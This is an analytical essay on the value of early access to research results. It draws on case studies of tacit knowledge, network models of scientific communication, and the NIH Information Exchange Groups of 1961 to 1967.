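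Biomedical journals have not become much quicker at accepting papers. Physics Today's *How long does it take to publish a research paper?* (2016) reports Daniel Himmelstein's analysis of papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature. The median time from submission to acceptance had been roughly 100 days for 30 years. At *Nature* it had risen from 85 days to 150. Someone who reads an early draft gains more time than these figures suggest, because they exclude production after acceptance and any time the paper spent at journals that rejected it. In Garvey, Lin and Nelson's data, a previous rejection delayed publication by an average of four months in the physical sciences and eight in the social sciences.

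Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, so their publication delays depend on submission deadlines. Suppose a conference accepts papers once a year and publishes them six months after the deadline. A result that is ready on the deadline waits six months, and one that just misses it waits eighteen. If results are ready at random times of year, the average wait is twelve months, half of it spent waiting for the deadline. A colleague who gets the draft as soon as it is ready sees the result an average of twelve months before publication.

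### When a lead of months matters

How much a five-month lead helps an insider depends on how long a follow-up study takes. If the study takes less time than the lead, the insider can finish it before an outsider has heard of the original result, and the outsider may then spend months repeating it. If it takes longer, the two researchers' work overlaps and the outsider still has some chance of finishing first.

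Garvey, Lin and Nelson found that a study took about a year. Suppose that two equally good teams each need between 8 and 16 months, with every length in that range equally likely. The outsiders win only if their study takes at least L months less than the insiders' study. For leads of up to eight months, the probability of this is

(8 − L)² / 128

With no lead, each team wins half the time. A lead of five or six weeks, the delay at a letter journal, cuts the outsiders' chance of winning to about 35%, and a lead of five months cuts it to 7%. If the lead is eight months or more, the outsiders can't win, even though the average study takes much longer than that. These figures assume that both teams start as soon as they hear and that only being first matters. An outsider who finishes second may still be useful by confirming the result.

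For quick work, the ratio L/T matters more than the race. If each follow-up is a calculation that takes a month, insiders with a five-month lead can do five in a row, each building on the last, before an outsider reads the original paper. The outsider is then working on a question that the insiders have moved on from. If each follow-up is a year-long experiment, the same lead puts the outsider less than half a study behind. This may be part of why theoretical physicists were so keen on preprints.

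Early news can also save work when researchers aren't competing to publish first. In the interferon survey, 48% of respondents said the exchange had prevented unnecessary duplication of research, and 57% said it had suggested new leads sooner than journals would have. Heenan and Weeks thought the wording of the early surveys revealed which answers the NIH hoped for, so these percentages are probably too high. But it's plausible that news is most valuable before a study begins, when the plan is easy to change. A researcher who hears it six months into an experiment may learn only that the time was wasted.

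Even a long lead is worth little if the news doesn't reach anyone who can use it, as happened with Crick's adaptor hypothesis.

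## Case studies of knowledge that papers did not carry

Publication dates can understate an insider's lead when a result depends on tacit knowledge, because other researchers may not catch up when the paper appears.

### The TEA laser

In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to make gas lasers more powerful by raising the gas pressure. But above a very low pressure, an electric current tends to collapse into an arc, like a small bolt of lightning, instead of energising the gas evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this by sending the current across the laser instead of along it, in pulses too short for an arc to form. Its Transversely Excited Atmospheric pressure laser, or TEA laser, first worked in early 1968 but stayed classified until 1970. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

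In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He asked each laboratory for the names of others, then looked for any he had missed by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checking grant applications and searching for citations of the original papers. He interviewed scientists at all seven, and later at five laboratories in North America. The laser suited the study because Collins could tell whether a laboratory had acquired the knowledge to build one by whether its laser worked.

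Several of the people Collins spoke to had tried to build a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, and none had succeeded. Apart from the inventors, every laboratory in the study that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or people who moved between them. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who knew all the particulars but had never built one. Getting the paper a year early would have helped a laboratory little compared with being able to visit one that had a working laser.

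Even visits often failed at first, because the laser builders themselves didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British group found the shape impossible to make. Meanwhile, another British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins thought cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

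### Truthful answers that gave little away

No laboratory told Collins that another had refused it a visit outright, and nearly all said that anyone could look round theirs. They protected their lead in subtler ways. Some showed visitors only part of the apparatus. Others answered every question but volunteered nothing, which works well against a visitor who doesn't know what to ask. One scientist claimed always to have told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Laboratories could be just as guarded in print. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that what you publish proves you have done it but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

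Collins put most of this down to competition. A British defence laboratory that he called Grimbledon helped the others, apparently because it was so far ahead that it had nothing to fear from them. The other six hardly cooperated. In eight of the fifteen pairs among them, the two laboratories hadn't heard of each other's work on the laser. They learned of each other through Collins's interviews, and he later told one laboratory about another's progress, but no new contacts followed. This accidental experiment was tiny, but it suggests that a directory of who was working on what would have changed little.

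Help mostly went to people the builders already knew. Collins mapped twelve links through which laboratories got useful information. Six grew out of earlier exchanges and five out of direct or indirect acquaintance. In one case, a scientist had been best man at the wedding of someone at the other laboratory. Only one link began with a letter from a stranger. Nearly every laboratory also preferred to help those who had something to offer in return, much as engineers at rival companies trade know-how. Newcomers are likely to lack both the contacts and the information to trade.

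### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, described a measurement that took about twenty years to get from Moscow to Glasgow. The quality factor, or Q, of a crystal is a measure of how slowly its vibrations die away. If the crystal vibrates f times a second, and the vibration takes τ seconds to shrink to about 37% of its original size, then

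Q = πfτ

A team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire. The crystals in these experiments vibrated roughly 40,000 times a second, and at that frequency a value of 400 million makes τ about 53 minutes. Western laboratories, which wanted sapphire for the mirrors of gravitational wave detectors, had never got above about 50 million, which makes τ less than seven minutes.

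To measure Q, experimenters hang the crystal from a thread in a vacuum, set it vibrating and watch the vibration die away. Anything that drains energy, such as friction between the thread and the crystal, lowers the measured Q. The Russians had published advice on reducing these losses, including putting pork fat where the thread touches the crystal, but they had no way to specify in writing how much fat was enough.

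In the summer of 1998 members of a Glasgow University group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. The Russian left a piece of sapphire behind, and the group tried twenty suspensions over three weeks without getting a Q above 20 million. The piece then turned out to be worse than he had said. In June 1999, after another visit and another week's work, they finally measured a Q of more than 100 million.

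Some of what the Glasgow physicists learned from the Russian was simple. He accepted a poorer vacuum for trial runs, which halved the two and a half hours of pumping, and he used a much shorter thread. A diagram in the Russians' book showed a short thread, but a reader could easily have thought the diagram wasn't meant literally. He greased the thread with lard or by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, and only some of the Glasgow physicists had suitable skin. According to the group's leader, the main lesson was patience. The group had been inclined to believe a value after a morning of consistent runs, whereas the Russian kept making tiny adjustments for days.

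Knowing how long to persist can be a large part of an insider's advantage. If a skilled experimenter succeeds on one run in seven, the chance of seven failures in a row is (6/7)⁷, or about 34%. About a third of equally skilled outsiders who planned to stop after seven runs would therefore see only failures and give up on a method that works. If they knew to try twenty times, fewer than 5% would give up. Collins suggested that authors should report how many attempts their first success took and how many a new one usually takes. This would add only a few lines to a paper and seems worth doing.

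The Glasgow group persisted because they had come to trust the Russians before seeing a high value. They were right to in this case, because mistakes in this measurement mostly push Q down, so a high reading was unlikely to be an accident. In a field where mistakes can easily produce a positive result, a group with the same trust could keep chasing an effect that isn't there.

Collins blamed tacit knowledge for only some of the delay. The Cold War had kept Russian and Western scientists apart, and Western physicists suspected that the Russians had better crystals. In July 1999 an Australian group mentioned that it had independently repeated the Russian results, using tungsten wire. Personal contact was therefore one way to repeat the results, but the Australians had managed without it at about the same time.

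### Feynman diagrams

Experimenters need to watch each other work, and theorists can also find a method hard to learn from a paper, even though they do much of their work on paper. The historian David Kaiser found in *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* (2005) that Feynman diagrams, one of the most important methods in theoretical physics, were very hard to learn that way.

In the 1940s theorists were struggling to calculate how electrons interact by exchanging photons, the particles of light. The answer is a sum over all the ways in which this can happen. Each exchanged photon brings in a factor of e², where e is the electron's charge, so the sum looks like

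A = e²A₁ + e⁴A₂ + e⁶A₃ + …

In suitable units e² is about 1/137, so the first few terms are usually enough. But A₂ alone covers nine ways for two electrons to exchange two photons. Each has its own integral, and most of these came out infinite. Richard Feynman drew a diagram for each possibility, with straight lines for electrons and wavy ones for photons, and turned each diagram into an integral. This made the terms much easier to track, and he could then remove the infinities one integral at a time.

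Feynman introduced his diagrams in the spring of 1948 at a private meeting of 28 theorists in Pennsylvania, and hardly anyone understood them. Hans Bethe, a world expert on the subject and Feynman's senior colleague at Cornell, repeatedly asked him for coaching. Robert Marshak, who had been at the meeting, had to ask Feynman to do calculations for him. Both men were insiders, but hearing about the method early didn't enable them to use it.

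Freeman Dyson, a younger physicist, did most to spread Feynman's diagrams. He talked with Feynman often that spring, and the two drove across the country in the summer. Dyson then worked out a derivation that showed others how to use the diagrams, and published it before Feynman published anything on them. Postdoctoral researchers on short appointments learned the method at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton while Dyson was there, and took it to their next jobs.

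Dyson and his fellow physicists kept up with each other's work through privately mailed papers. According to Roth, Dyson got staff at the Institute for Advanced Study to make a hundred copies of one manuscript to hand out at a conference in January 1949, and the Institute's director, Robert Oppenheimer, sent copies to colleagues. Anyone outside this circle knew almost nothing of the latest work until it reached the journals months later.

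The confusion continued after publication. In the winter of 1950 a graduate student and two postdocs exchanged increasingly detailed letters, trying to work out why they kept getting different answers to the same calculation. In 1953 Stanford's senior theorist still thought a student's understanding of the diagrams worth mentioning in a letter of recommendation.

It's hard to say how much of this was due to tacit knowledge. *Drawing Theories Apart*, a Physics Today review of Kaiser's longer history, points out that Feynman was slow to publish. Outsiders therefore had little to read at first. The calculations were also difficult for everybody. Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll did one of the first in 1949, and other physicists didn't find the algebraic errors in it until eight years later. *The power of a good idea* applies models of epidemics to the spread of the diagrams in the United States,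 Japan and the Soviet Union. But even a close fit wouldn't prove that physicists learned the skill in person, because each new user could also publish papers for others to learn from.

### Talk and print in particle physics

The anthropologist Sharon Traweek published a book in 1988 based on her fieldwork among particle physicists. According to *Beams of particles and papers* (Delfanti, 2016), they rarely read journals or visited the library. They wanted to know about work before it was published, and they found out by talking, which Traweek called gossip. They scanned preprints, but "primarily to find out who to talk to" (quoted by Roth). By the time a result was in print, nobody was disputing it, so it no longer interested them. Articles were a record of who had done what, and citations were like royalties. An outsider who read every article would miss the arguments, and presumably also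 which results the insiders privately doubted.

Traweek may have separated talk from print too sharply. Roth points out that the early users of Feynman diagrams relied on both, and mailed papers to each other when they couldn't meet. Physicists have also since moved from private mailing lists to arXiv. Delfanti interviewed twenty of them in 2015 and concluded that arXiv had become central to the community, though physicists might still discuss physics mainly in person. One postdoc said, "Often I know in advance what people have been doing."

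### What surveys miss, and what case studies miss

Collins meant the laser study partly as a criticism of sociometric surveys. Crawford, for example, had counted two sleep researchers as tied if they were in contact at least three times in a year. Collins thought the number was arbitrary. Counting contacts is also a poor way to tell whether someone has learned a skill. Four of the twelve laser links involved a person going to work at another laboratory. Under a rule like Crawford's, a student's six-month stay might count as one contact, too few for a tie, while three short phone calls would be enough.

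Collins also drew on the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who had argued that the only link between two close-knit groups is usually a weak one. If the two people it connects were close, their friends would tend to meet and soon form other links. A scientist may therefore get new ideas from another field through an acquaintance they barely remember and would not name in a questionnaire about important contacts.

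A case study can trace what people passed on and whether it worked. Collins left unproductive visits off his map, but a survey would probably have counted them. He could also find out what polite hosts withheld.

The main weakness is the small number of cases. Collins studied twelve laboratories and one device, and accepted that the field was probably unusually well suited to his argument, because it was new and much of the skill was visible in the hardware. He relied on scientists' memories, and they may have played down how much their rivals had helped them. Selection is also a problem, since laboratories with good contacts may have had more money or experience too.

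Collins could also have missed a laboratory that quietly built its laser from the journals, since asking around is a bad way to find people whom nobody knows. His three other searches found no such laboratory, but they located only three, four and one of the seven he already knew about. If an isolated laboratory was as likely to turn up in each search as those seven were, and the searches were independent, it would have escaped all of them with probability

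(4/7) × (3/7) × (6/7) ≈ 21%

The evidence that nobody in Britain managed it from print alone is therefore fairly good, but not conclusive.

### When a skill becomes routine

An obvious reply is that tacit knowledge often doesn't stay tacit. People write textbooks, sell kits and run training courses. How well this works depends on why the knowledge was missing from the paper. Collins distinguished five kinds of knowledge that visitors pick up:

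| Kind | Why the paper lacks it | Example | What might replace a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The authors hold it back, or the journal has no room | Answering only the questions a visitor asks | Franker or longer papers |
| Mismatched salience | The authors don't realise that readers need it | Using a short thread | Questions from readers |
| Ostensive | People can show it but not describe it | The right amount of grease | Perhaps film |
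| Unrecognised | Nobody knows that it matters | An electrical property of one laser's transformer | Research that explains it |
| Uncognizable | People do it without knowing how | Speaking grammatically | Perhaps nothing |

Collins found concealment the least interesting kind philosophically, but it matters most for fairness, because insiders could often end it whenever they liked.

Building the laser and using the diagrams both became more routine. Two Canadian firms were soon making TEA lasers, and a British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own. A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers, but an American group following it still began by phoning the authors to check the tolerances. In the early 1950s, evaluating a few Feynman diagrams by hand was enough for a publication. By the 1960s physicists could learn the diagrams from textbooks, and by the end of the century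 software could evaluate a thousand simple ones in about five minutes.

Tacit knowledge needn't shut outsiders out for good, but a textbook comes too late for someone who wants to contribute while the subject is new, because the early discoveries will already have been made. Teaching people in person is faster, but it takes up the time of the few who have the skill. One of the TEA laser's inventors travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and reported that the demand for lectures and conference appearances had halted development for a year.

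## Mathematical models of communication among researchers

In a mathematical model, a theorist can change who hears what and keep everything else the same. This makes it possible to study how a field might develop if its members shared more or less, which a case study can't show. The results depend on the model's assumptions, so we also need to know which real fields fit them.

### Zollman's model

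In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman asked whether scientists always do better as a group when they hear more of each other's results. In his first example, four medical researchers can use an old treatment that they understand well or a new one that may be better or worse. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only the last two try the new one.

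The new treatment is in fact better, but C and D both get slightly disappointing results, which have a probability of 0.4 if it is better and 0.6 if it is worse. By Bayes's rule, each such result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6. If everyone hears both results, D's odds become

(0.66 / 0.34) × (0.4 / 0.6)² ≈ 0.86

which is a probability of 0.46. The other three are even more doubtful, so all four now use the old treatment. This teaches them nothing about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

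If D hadn't heard C's result, D would have stayed at 0.56 and tried again. Hearing it even one round late might be enough to keep D trying. By then D would have run a second trial, which has a 60% chance of going well, and if it did, D would still be at 0.56 after hearing C's bad result. Delayed results can therefore keep a good method from being abandoned, but they can also keep a bad one in use for longer.

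The full model has more people and many rounds:

1. The old method succeeds half the time. The new one succeeds with probability 0.5 + ε, but the researchers think it could equally be 0.5 − ε.
2. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new method is better.
3. In each round, researchers whose belief is above 0.5 try the new method n times. The others use the old one.
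4. All of them update by Bayes's rule on their own results and those of their neighbours in the network.
5. The run ends when everyone uses the old method, or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

Zollman set ε at 0.001 and n at 1,000. At these values, about 46% of batches contain fewer than 500 successes and are therefore misleading.

He compared a ring, where each researcher hears from two neighbours, with a complete network, where everyone hears from everyone. He also tried a wheel, which is a ring plus one person in contact with all the others. Over 10,000 runs of each, researchers in the ring found the better method most often and those in the complete network least often, but those in the complete network were much faster. Among all possible networks of six people, the success rate ranged from roughly 80% to 90%, and the most reliable networks were generally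 slow.

In a complete network, an unlucky batch of results reaches everyone and can push them all below 0.5 in the same round. In a ring, it reaches only three people, and the rest keep testing. Zollman compared the complete six-person network with the most reliable one and found that about four times as many people changed method after a disappointing round in the complete network.

In the six-person networks, success depended on how many links there were and had no correlation with how unequally they were spread. This suggests that the wheel's poor result was not due to the person at its hub, who resembles the core scientists in Crane's and Crawford's surveys. Zollman concluded that if we want accuracy above all, "we should prefer communities made up of more isolated individuals". This conclusion gives little support to invisible colleges, since a college whose members share everything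 is a complete network.

### How often less sharing helps

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with a much wider range of values. For ten researchers and batches of 1,000, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51% of the time. It vanished at 52.5%, where only about 5% of batches make the new method look worse than the old one. Larger batches also shrank the advantage. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original values, the complete network was right in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The ring was right in every run, a gain of less than one percentage point, but took 1,977 rounds.

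The effect therefore occurs only when there are few researchers, little data and two nearly equal methods. A small new specialty with noisy experiments might meet the first two conditions, and that is where we would expect to find an invisible college. The third condition makes the effect less worrying, because when ε is 0.001, settling on the worse method causes one extra failure per thousand uses. That would matter seriously only if the slightly better method later led to something much better.

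Rosenstock and colleagues also found it odd to recommend sharing less data just when data are scarce. They preferred that some stubborn or exploratory researchers keep testing the less promising method, or that a field demand more evidence before dropping one. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) likewise found in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* that cutting connections is only one of several ways to avoid settling too early. But Wu and O'Connor (2021) pointed out that continuing to pursue rival approaches can delay agreement on a correct theory.

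Zollman's survey of the field, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), accepts that the benefit depends on the difficulty of the problem. The survey cites several laboratory experiments in which limiting what people heard from each other sometimes helped the group find good solutions. The kind of task matters too. In a 1955 experiment, Harold Guetzkow and Herbert Simon dealt out fragments of a poker deck and asked each team to find the strongest hand. Teams that communicated through one central person did best, and those arranged in a ring did worst. Nobody's cards were misleading, so there was nothing to gain from isolation. The search for transfer RNA looks more like this task than like Zollman's, since Crick had the theory and Hoagland and Zamecnik had the molecule.

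To test the model on real science, we would need cases in which a field dropped a better method, along with the dates on which each group heard the discouraging results. Historians can find methods that somebody later revived much more easily than ones that nobody went back to.

### David's model of an invisible college

The researchers in Zollman's model exchange data, but real researchers also exchange opinions. The economist Paul David modelled the exchange of opinions in *Communication Norms and the Collective Cognitive Performance of 'Invisible Colleges'* (1997). In his model, each researcher either accepts or rejects a claim. At random moments, a researcher adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour.

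David called this a caricature but gave a reason why scientists might behave similarly. Suppose scientists earn the most credit for being right alone and the least for being wrong alone. Compared with agreeing, a scientist who disagrees with colleagues then gains credit if they are wrong and loses credit if they are right. If the loss would be larger than the gain, it is safer to agree.

In a finite network of this kind, everyone ends up with the same opinion. If all researchers have the same number of neighbours, each act of copying is as likely to add a supporter as to remove one, so the expected number of supporters never changes. At the end it is either zero or everyone, and so

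P(everyone accepts the claim) = share who accepted it at the start

If 60 of 100 researchers start out accepting a claim, there is a 60% chance that all of them will end up accepting it, whether or not it is true. Their eventual agreement is therefore no evidence beyond the opinions they started with. *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026) tested five communication structures with artificial agents, and accuracy improved under all of them, but it warns that a group can come to agree more while becoming less accurate.

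David thought that science usually escapes this trap because results keep contradicting false claims and creating new dissenters. Whether the dissent spreads depends on two norms of openness.

If too many members keep their findings to themselves, news can't spread beyond small clusters. David took this idea from percolation theory, the mathematics of how fluids seep through porous material. Crawford's sleep researchers provide a rough example. If their contacts were random, they had about 1.8 each. News can spread widely only if the average sharer has more than one contact who also shares, so the network would break up if more than about 44% withheld their results. Even if only 20% did, the largest connected group would fall from 73% of the field to 54% of those who still shared.

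The other norm is to judge claims without regard to who makes them, which keeps the group open to newcomers. In a compact network, the majority quickly wins over any small group of dissenters. David argued that a more varied membership makes the network less compact, so minority views last longer. In Zollman's groups, dissent lasts because members hear less from one another.

David's explanation of why rivals share is less encouraging for outsiders. Two researchers who have each solved half of a problem are both tempted to keep quiet, take the other's half and publish first. Both withhold if they will deal with each other only once, but sharing can be worthwhile if they expect to meet again and remember who cheated. A group of more than two must also deter members from trading its news elsewhere. It does this by expelling those who do, and leaks are easier to trace in a small group. Members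 of a college that admitted everyone might therefore share less. David thought that a general custom of openness reduces this problem, because people who expect cooperation are more willing to start cooperating.

Sharing opinions can sometimes help researchers choose the better theory. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulated sixteen scientists choosing between two theories of burning, the old phlogiston theory and the oxygen theory. Eight observed how much gas a burning substance took up, and eight observed its change in mass, the only measurement for which the theories made different predictions. When the scientists shared only what each theory predicted, the gas observers favoured phlogiston and the mass observers favoured oxygen. When they also shared which theory they favoured, both groups favoured oxygen. An outsider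 who reads the published numbers but never hears insiders' opinions of them could favour the wrong theory, as the gas observers did at first.

The result also depends on why people follow each other. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) takes a model similar to Zollman's, adds a wish to act like one's neighbours, and finds that a group can then stay permanently split. To find out how much real scientists copy each other, we could ask for their opinions repeatedly and see whether these change after new results or after talking to colleagues. According to Zollman's survey, two experiments have confirmed that groups' estimates lean towards the first guesses of their best-connected members.

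### Keeping up with the front

Researchers must also divide their time between new work and catching up. Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*, modelled a field of N people who each act once per unit of time on average. In one version everybody knows who is ahead. Those at the front each add a step of new knowledge when they act, and everyone else catches up with the front. The field then advances at about

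√(2N/π)

steps per unit of time, which is 8 steps for 100 people and 4 for 25. An invisible college of 25 that shut out the other 75 would therefore advance at half the speed that all 100 could reach together.

In the other version, nobody knows who is ahead, so researchers catch up with randomly chosen colleagues. Even with the best division of time, the formula gives a maximum of about 1.44 steps, no matter how large the field is. Knowing whom to learn from is therefore very valuable, and may be among the most useful things insiders know.

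These results depend on two strong assumptions. The first is that anyone can catch up in a single action, which Collins's laser builders couldn't do. The second, in the faster version, is that only people at the front contribute anything new, so an outsider can't supply knowledge they lack. Records of how long newcomers to a field take to produce original work would help to test both.

### Cumulative advantage

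Cumulative advantage means that early success makes later success easier. A head start alone doesn't produce it. If two groups work without a break and the first starts every project five months before the second, the first group finishes each project five months earlier, but both complete about the same number. The first group completes more only if the second has to wait again before each project.

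Suppose two equally good groups each take 12 months to do a project, and each project has to build on another laboratory's latest result. The insiders wait 3 months for that result and the outsiders wait 8, a five-month difference that is close to the average lead members of the NIH groups reported. Each project then takes the insiders 15 months and the outsiders 20, so in five years the insiders complete four projects and the outsiders complete three.

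How the wait changes after that depends on how papers attract contacts. Each paper may bring a new contact, who shortens the wait by a month. Alternatively, other laboratories may send drafts only to the leading group, so that the outsiders' wait grows by four months every five years. In both cases, the insiders' wait falls to zero after the first period.

| Projects completed | Insiders | Outsiders, if every paper brings a contact | Outsiders, if contacts go to the leader |
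|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 5 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Years 6 to 10 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Years 11 to 15 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 2.1 |

If every paper brings a contact, the outsiders fall further behind at first but then recover, because the insiders' wait can't go below zero. If contacts go to the leader, the gap keeps growing. It therefore matters whether contacts are scarce. Copies of a draft need not be scarce, but a skilled colleague has time for only a limited number of visits.

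Researchers who lose a race also seem to lose less credit than one might expect. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* used a public database of protein structures to identify races in structural biology, and found that the losing teams received 21% fewer citations than the winners. In the hypothetical race in the section on delays, a five-month lag cut the outsiders' chance of winning from 50% to 7%. If the same citation gap applied there, the lag would reduce the outsiders' expected citations by only about 10%. That is still enough to start the process, especially if it happens in every project.

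Rubin and Schneider's *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* models scientists who credit whoever they believe made a discovery first. If two people make the same discovery at once, who gets the credit depends on their positions in the network, according to Modeling Commons' *Rubin and Schneider (2021)*, which describes a replication. Groups at the edge of a network could therefore lose credit without anyone intending it.

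Petersen and Penner (2014), in *Inequality and cumulative advantage in science careers*, studied publications in highly competitive journals and found that careers were about as unequal as cumulative advantage would make them. But large differences in ability could produce the same pattern. Heesen (2017), in *Academic Superstars*, showed that a preference for reading the best work is enough to create a few stars, and argued that we can't tell whether they are very competent or mostly lucky. Better evidence would come from studying groups with similar records that gained or lost early access to results for reasons unrelated to their work, and recording when they heard each result, started each project and made each new contact.

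## The NIH Information Exchange Groups, 1961 to 1967

The NIH gave several thousand biologists early access to each other's papers from 1961 until it ended the scheme in 1967. Nobody tracked the members' work closely enough to show what difference the access made, but the scheme produced survey answers, accounts and a bitter argument about whether it was fair.

### How the groups worked

Errett Albritton, a 70-year-old administrator at the NIH, and the biochemists David Green and Philip Handler devised the Information Exchange Groups in January 1961. Each group covered one narrow field. A member mailed a paper, comment or question to the NIH, where staff photographed the pages, printed copies and sent one to everybody else in the group. The NIH called each item a memo. Nobody refereed or edited the memos, and members paid nothing.

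Every new member received a list of conditions, which Heenan and Weeks reprint. Members had to be active researchers in the field. They agreed to contribute memos as well as receive them, though each could decide what to send and when. They also promised to treat any finding in a memo as a personal communication from a colleague, and to give its author due credit if a question of priority came up. Hundreds of people could vouch for the date of a memo, compared with only about twenty for Crick's adaptor note. Albritton claimed that an author who sent a paper through a group was "better protected" than one who only published it.

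Members could nominate others, and anyone could apply, but the group's chair, usually a leading scientist in the field, decided whom to admit. The founders first proposed a circle of "leading investigators", according to Cobb, but soon opened the groups to anyone "above the level of graduate student". Neither Cobb nor Heenan and Weeks report how many applicants the chairs turned away.

Some well-connected scientists saw no need for the groups. Crick told Albritton in 1961 that there was "far too much careless and rapid communication already". Sydney Brenner wrote in 1963 that "the informal contacts that already exist facilitate enough exchange of information". That was probably true for Brenner, but it may not have been for biologists who had no colleague like Crick. Crick later changed his mind, and in 1965 he proposed Brenner and others for the planned group on nucleic acids. That group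 circulated his "wobble hypothesis", which explains how one transfer RNA can recognise more than one word of the genetic code.

### Growth and cost

The first group, on how cells extract energy from food, started with 32 members and doubled about every sixteen months. Green described it in *Science* in January 1964, and six more groups followed. By February 1967 the seven groups had 3,663 members in 46 countries and had circulated 2,561 memos. The last column of this table is the favourable share of the comments that members wrote on the final questionnaire, as Heenan and Weeks classified them:

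| Group | Members | Outside the US | Favourable comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy in cells | 735 | 46% | 64% |
| Blood clotting | 127 | 57% | 71% |
| Computer simulation of biological systems | 171 | 19% | 32% |
| Muscle contraction | 297 | 41% | 67% |
| Immunopathology | 611 | 45% | 47% |
| Interferon | 250 | 42% | 83% |
| Nucleic acids and the genetic code | 1,472 | 39% | 57% |

Green said the groups kept researchers abroad, including some in communist countries, as well informed as Americans. The groups had 101 members in the Soviet Union and 133 in Japan, but only ten in all of Africa.

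The cost grew faster than the membership. If each of N members sends m memos a year, and everyone else in the group gets a copy of each, the NIH has to mail

m × N × (N − 1) ≈ mN²

copies, so doubling a group quadruples the bill. In late 1965 the NIH was mailing about 337,000 copies a year to 1,800 members, at a cost of 48 cents a copy or $89 a member. For 1966 it projected a total cost of over $400,000 at 41 cents a copy, which means nearly a million copies. Members of the nucleic-acid group were receiving about 15 memos a week. At that rate the group would have needed over 1.1 million copies a year, costing about $470,000, which is more than the projection for all seven groups together.

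Some members suggested dividing the groups. Splitting a group into k equal parts would cut the number of copies by a factor of k, but each paper would then reach fewer people. As long as the NIH mailed paper copies, it had no other way to make the scheme cheaper.

### What members got out of it

Members praised the exchange in early surveys. In December 1964 Green wrote to 50 of the leading members of the first group, which he chaired. Of the 43 who replied, 42 said the exchange made it easier to keep up with the literature, and 36 thought it had intensified progress in the field. One of the doubters wrote, "Activity, yes; progress?" In the interferon group's 1965 survey, 96% of respondents thought progress had sped up. Heenan and Weeks objected to the leading questions in both surveys and said Green had probably not chosen a random sample. Members were also answering the chair of their own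 group, which probably made their replies more favorable.

In its final questionnaire, which 1,077 members returned, the NIH asked members to identify by number any memos that had influenced their research decisions, and to say how. Only 483 people answered this question. Of these, 456 described 1,021 cases in which a memo had improved a decision, including 235 people who said that a memo had saved them from unnecessarily duplicating work. Eight people reported a bad influence.

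Cobb reports that 94% of respondents said a memo had helped with a decision, but only 483 people answered this question, and a member whom no memo had helped had little reason to answer it. The 456 who reported such help are 42% of those who returned the questionnaire and 12% of all members. The NIH thought the answers obviously understated the benefit, and Heenan and Weeks replied that this wasn't obvious at all. The NIH may well have been right, since few people can remember the number of a memo they read two years ago. If we take the answers at face value, at least one member in eight got something specific out of the exchange, which seems a decent return on about $100 per member per year.

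Members said that on average they read about 40% of the memos completely or in large part, only the abstract or summary of 32%, and only the title of most of the rest. Heenan and Weeks were less impressed, and concluded that 64% of respondents read a tenth or less of the material. That looks too harsh, because the figure refers only to memos read from start to finish, and half of the answers on that point in their table (307 of 615) were a tenth or less.

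The number of memos can't be the main reason members skipped so many. Members of the nucleic-acid group read about a third of what they received, which was still five papers a week. Members of the computer simulation group received less than one memo a week and read no larger a share. Members of the interferon and blood-clotting groups read a much larger share of the work circulated in their own groups, probably because their interests were more similar. About 90% of respondents said that screening out unwanted memos was no problem, and fewer than one in five would have accepted abstracts instead of full papers.

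The founders had also hoped for debate, but there was little. About 90% of the memos in Green's own group were papers that journals later published, and across all the groups about 80% were articles. Given a list of ways the exchange had sped up progress, only 12% of the interferon researchers picked comments on a manuscript before publication. The most common complaint on the final questionnaire, made 152 times, was that members should circulate more informal material or shorter papers.

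Part of the explanation may be that each memo went to several hundred people, including rivals. A biologist who would happily share a half-formed idea with a friend might send the group only a finished paper, and the promise of credit gave authors another reason to wait until they had one. Many members sent nothing, and Heenan and Weeks suggest that about half took no part beyond joining. An outsider who joined therefore received papers early but still missed most of the informal discussion.

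### The case against the groups

In April 1966 the American Association of Immunologists, which published *The Journal of Immunology*, discussed the immunopathology group at its annual meeting. The group had attracted about 600 members in little more than a year. The critics' first objection was that it was unfair and improper for a government agency to spend public money on papers that only a selected circle could read.

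The immunologists also thought the memos were effectively publications. Authors sent in complete manuscripts, and other scientists listed them in bibliographies, but no referee had checked them. If this continued, they thought, the memos might eventually replace the journals. They also complained that people were using the exchange to establish priority, that circulating an accepted paper infringed the journal's copyright, and that the exchange only sped up communication between people who would later read the same articles anyway. They thought the money should go to research. The meeting voted 56 to 39 against the group's continuing to publish.

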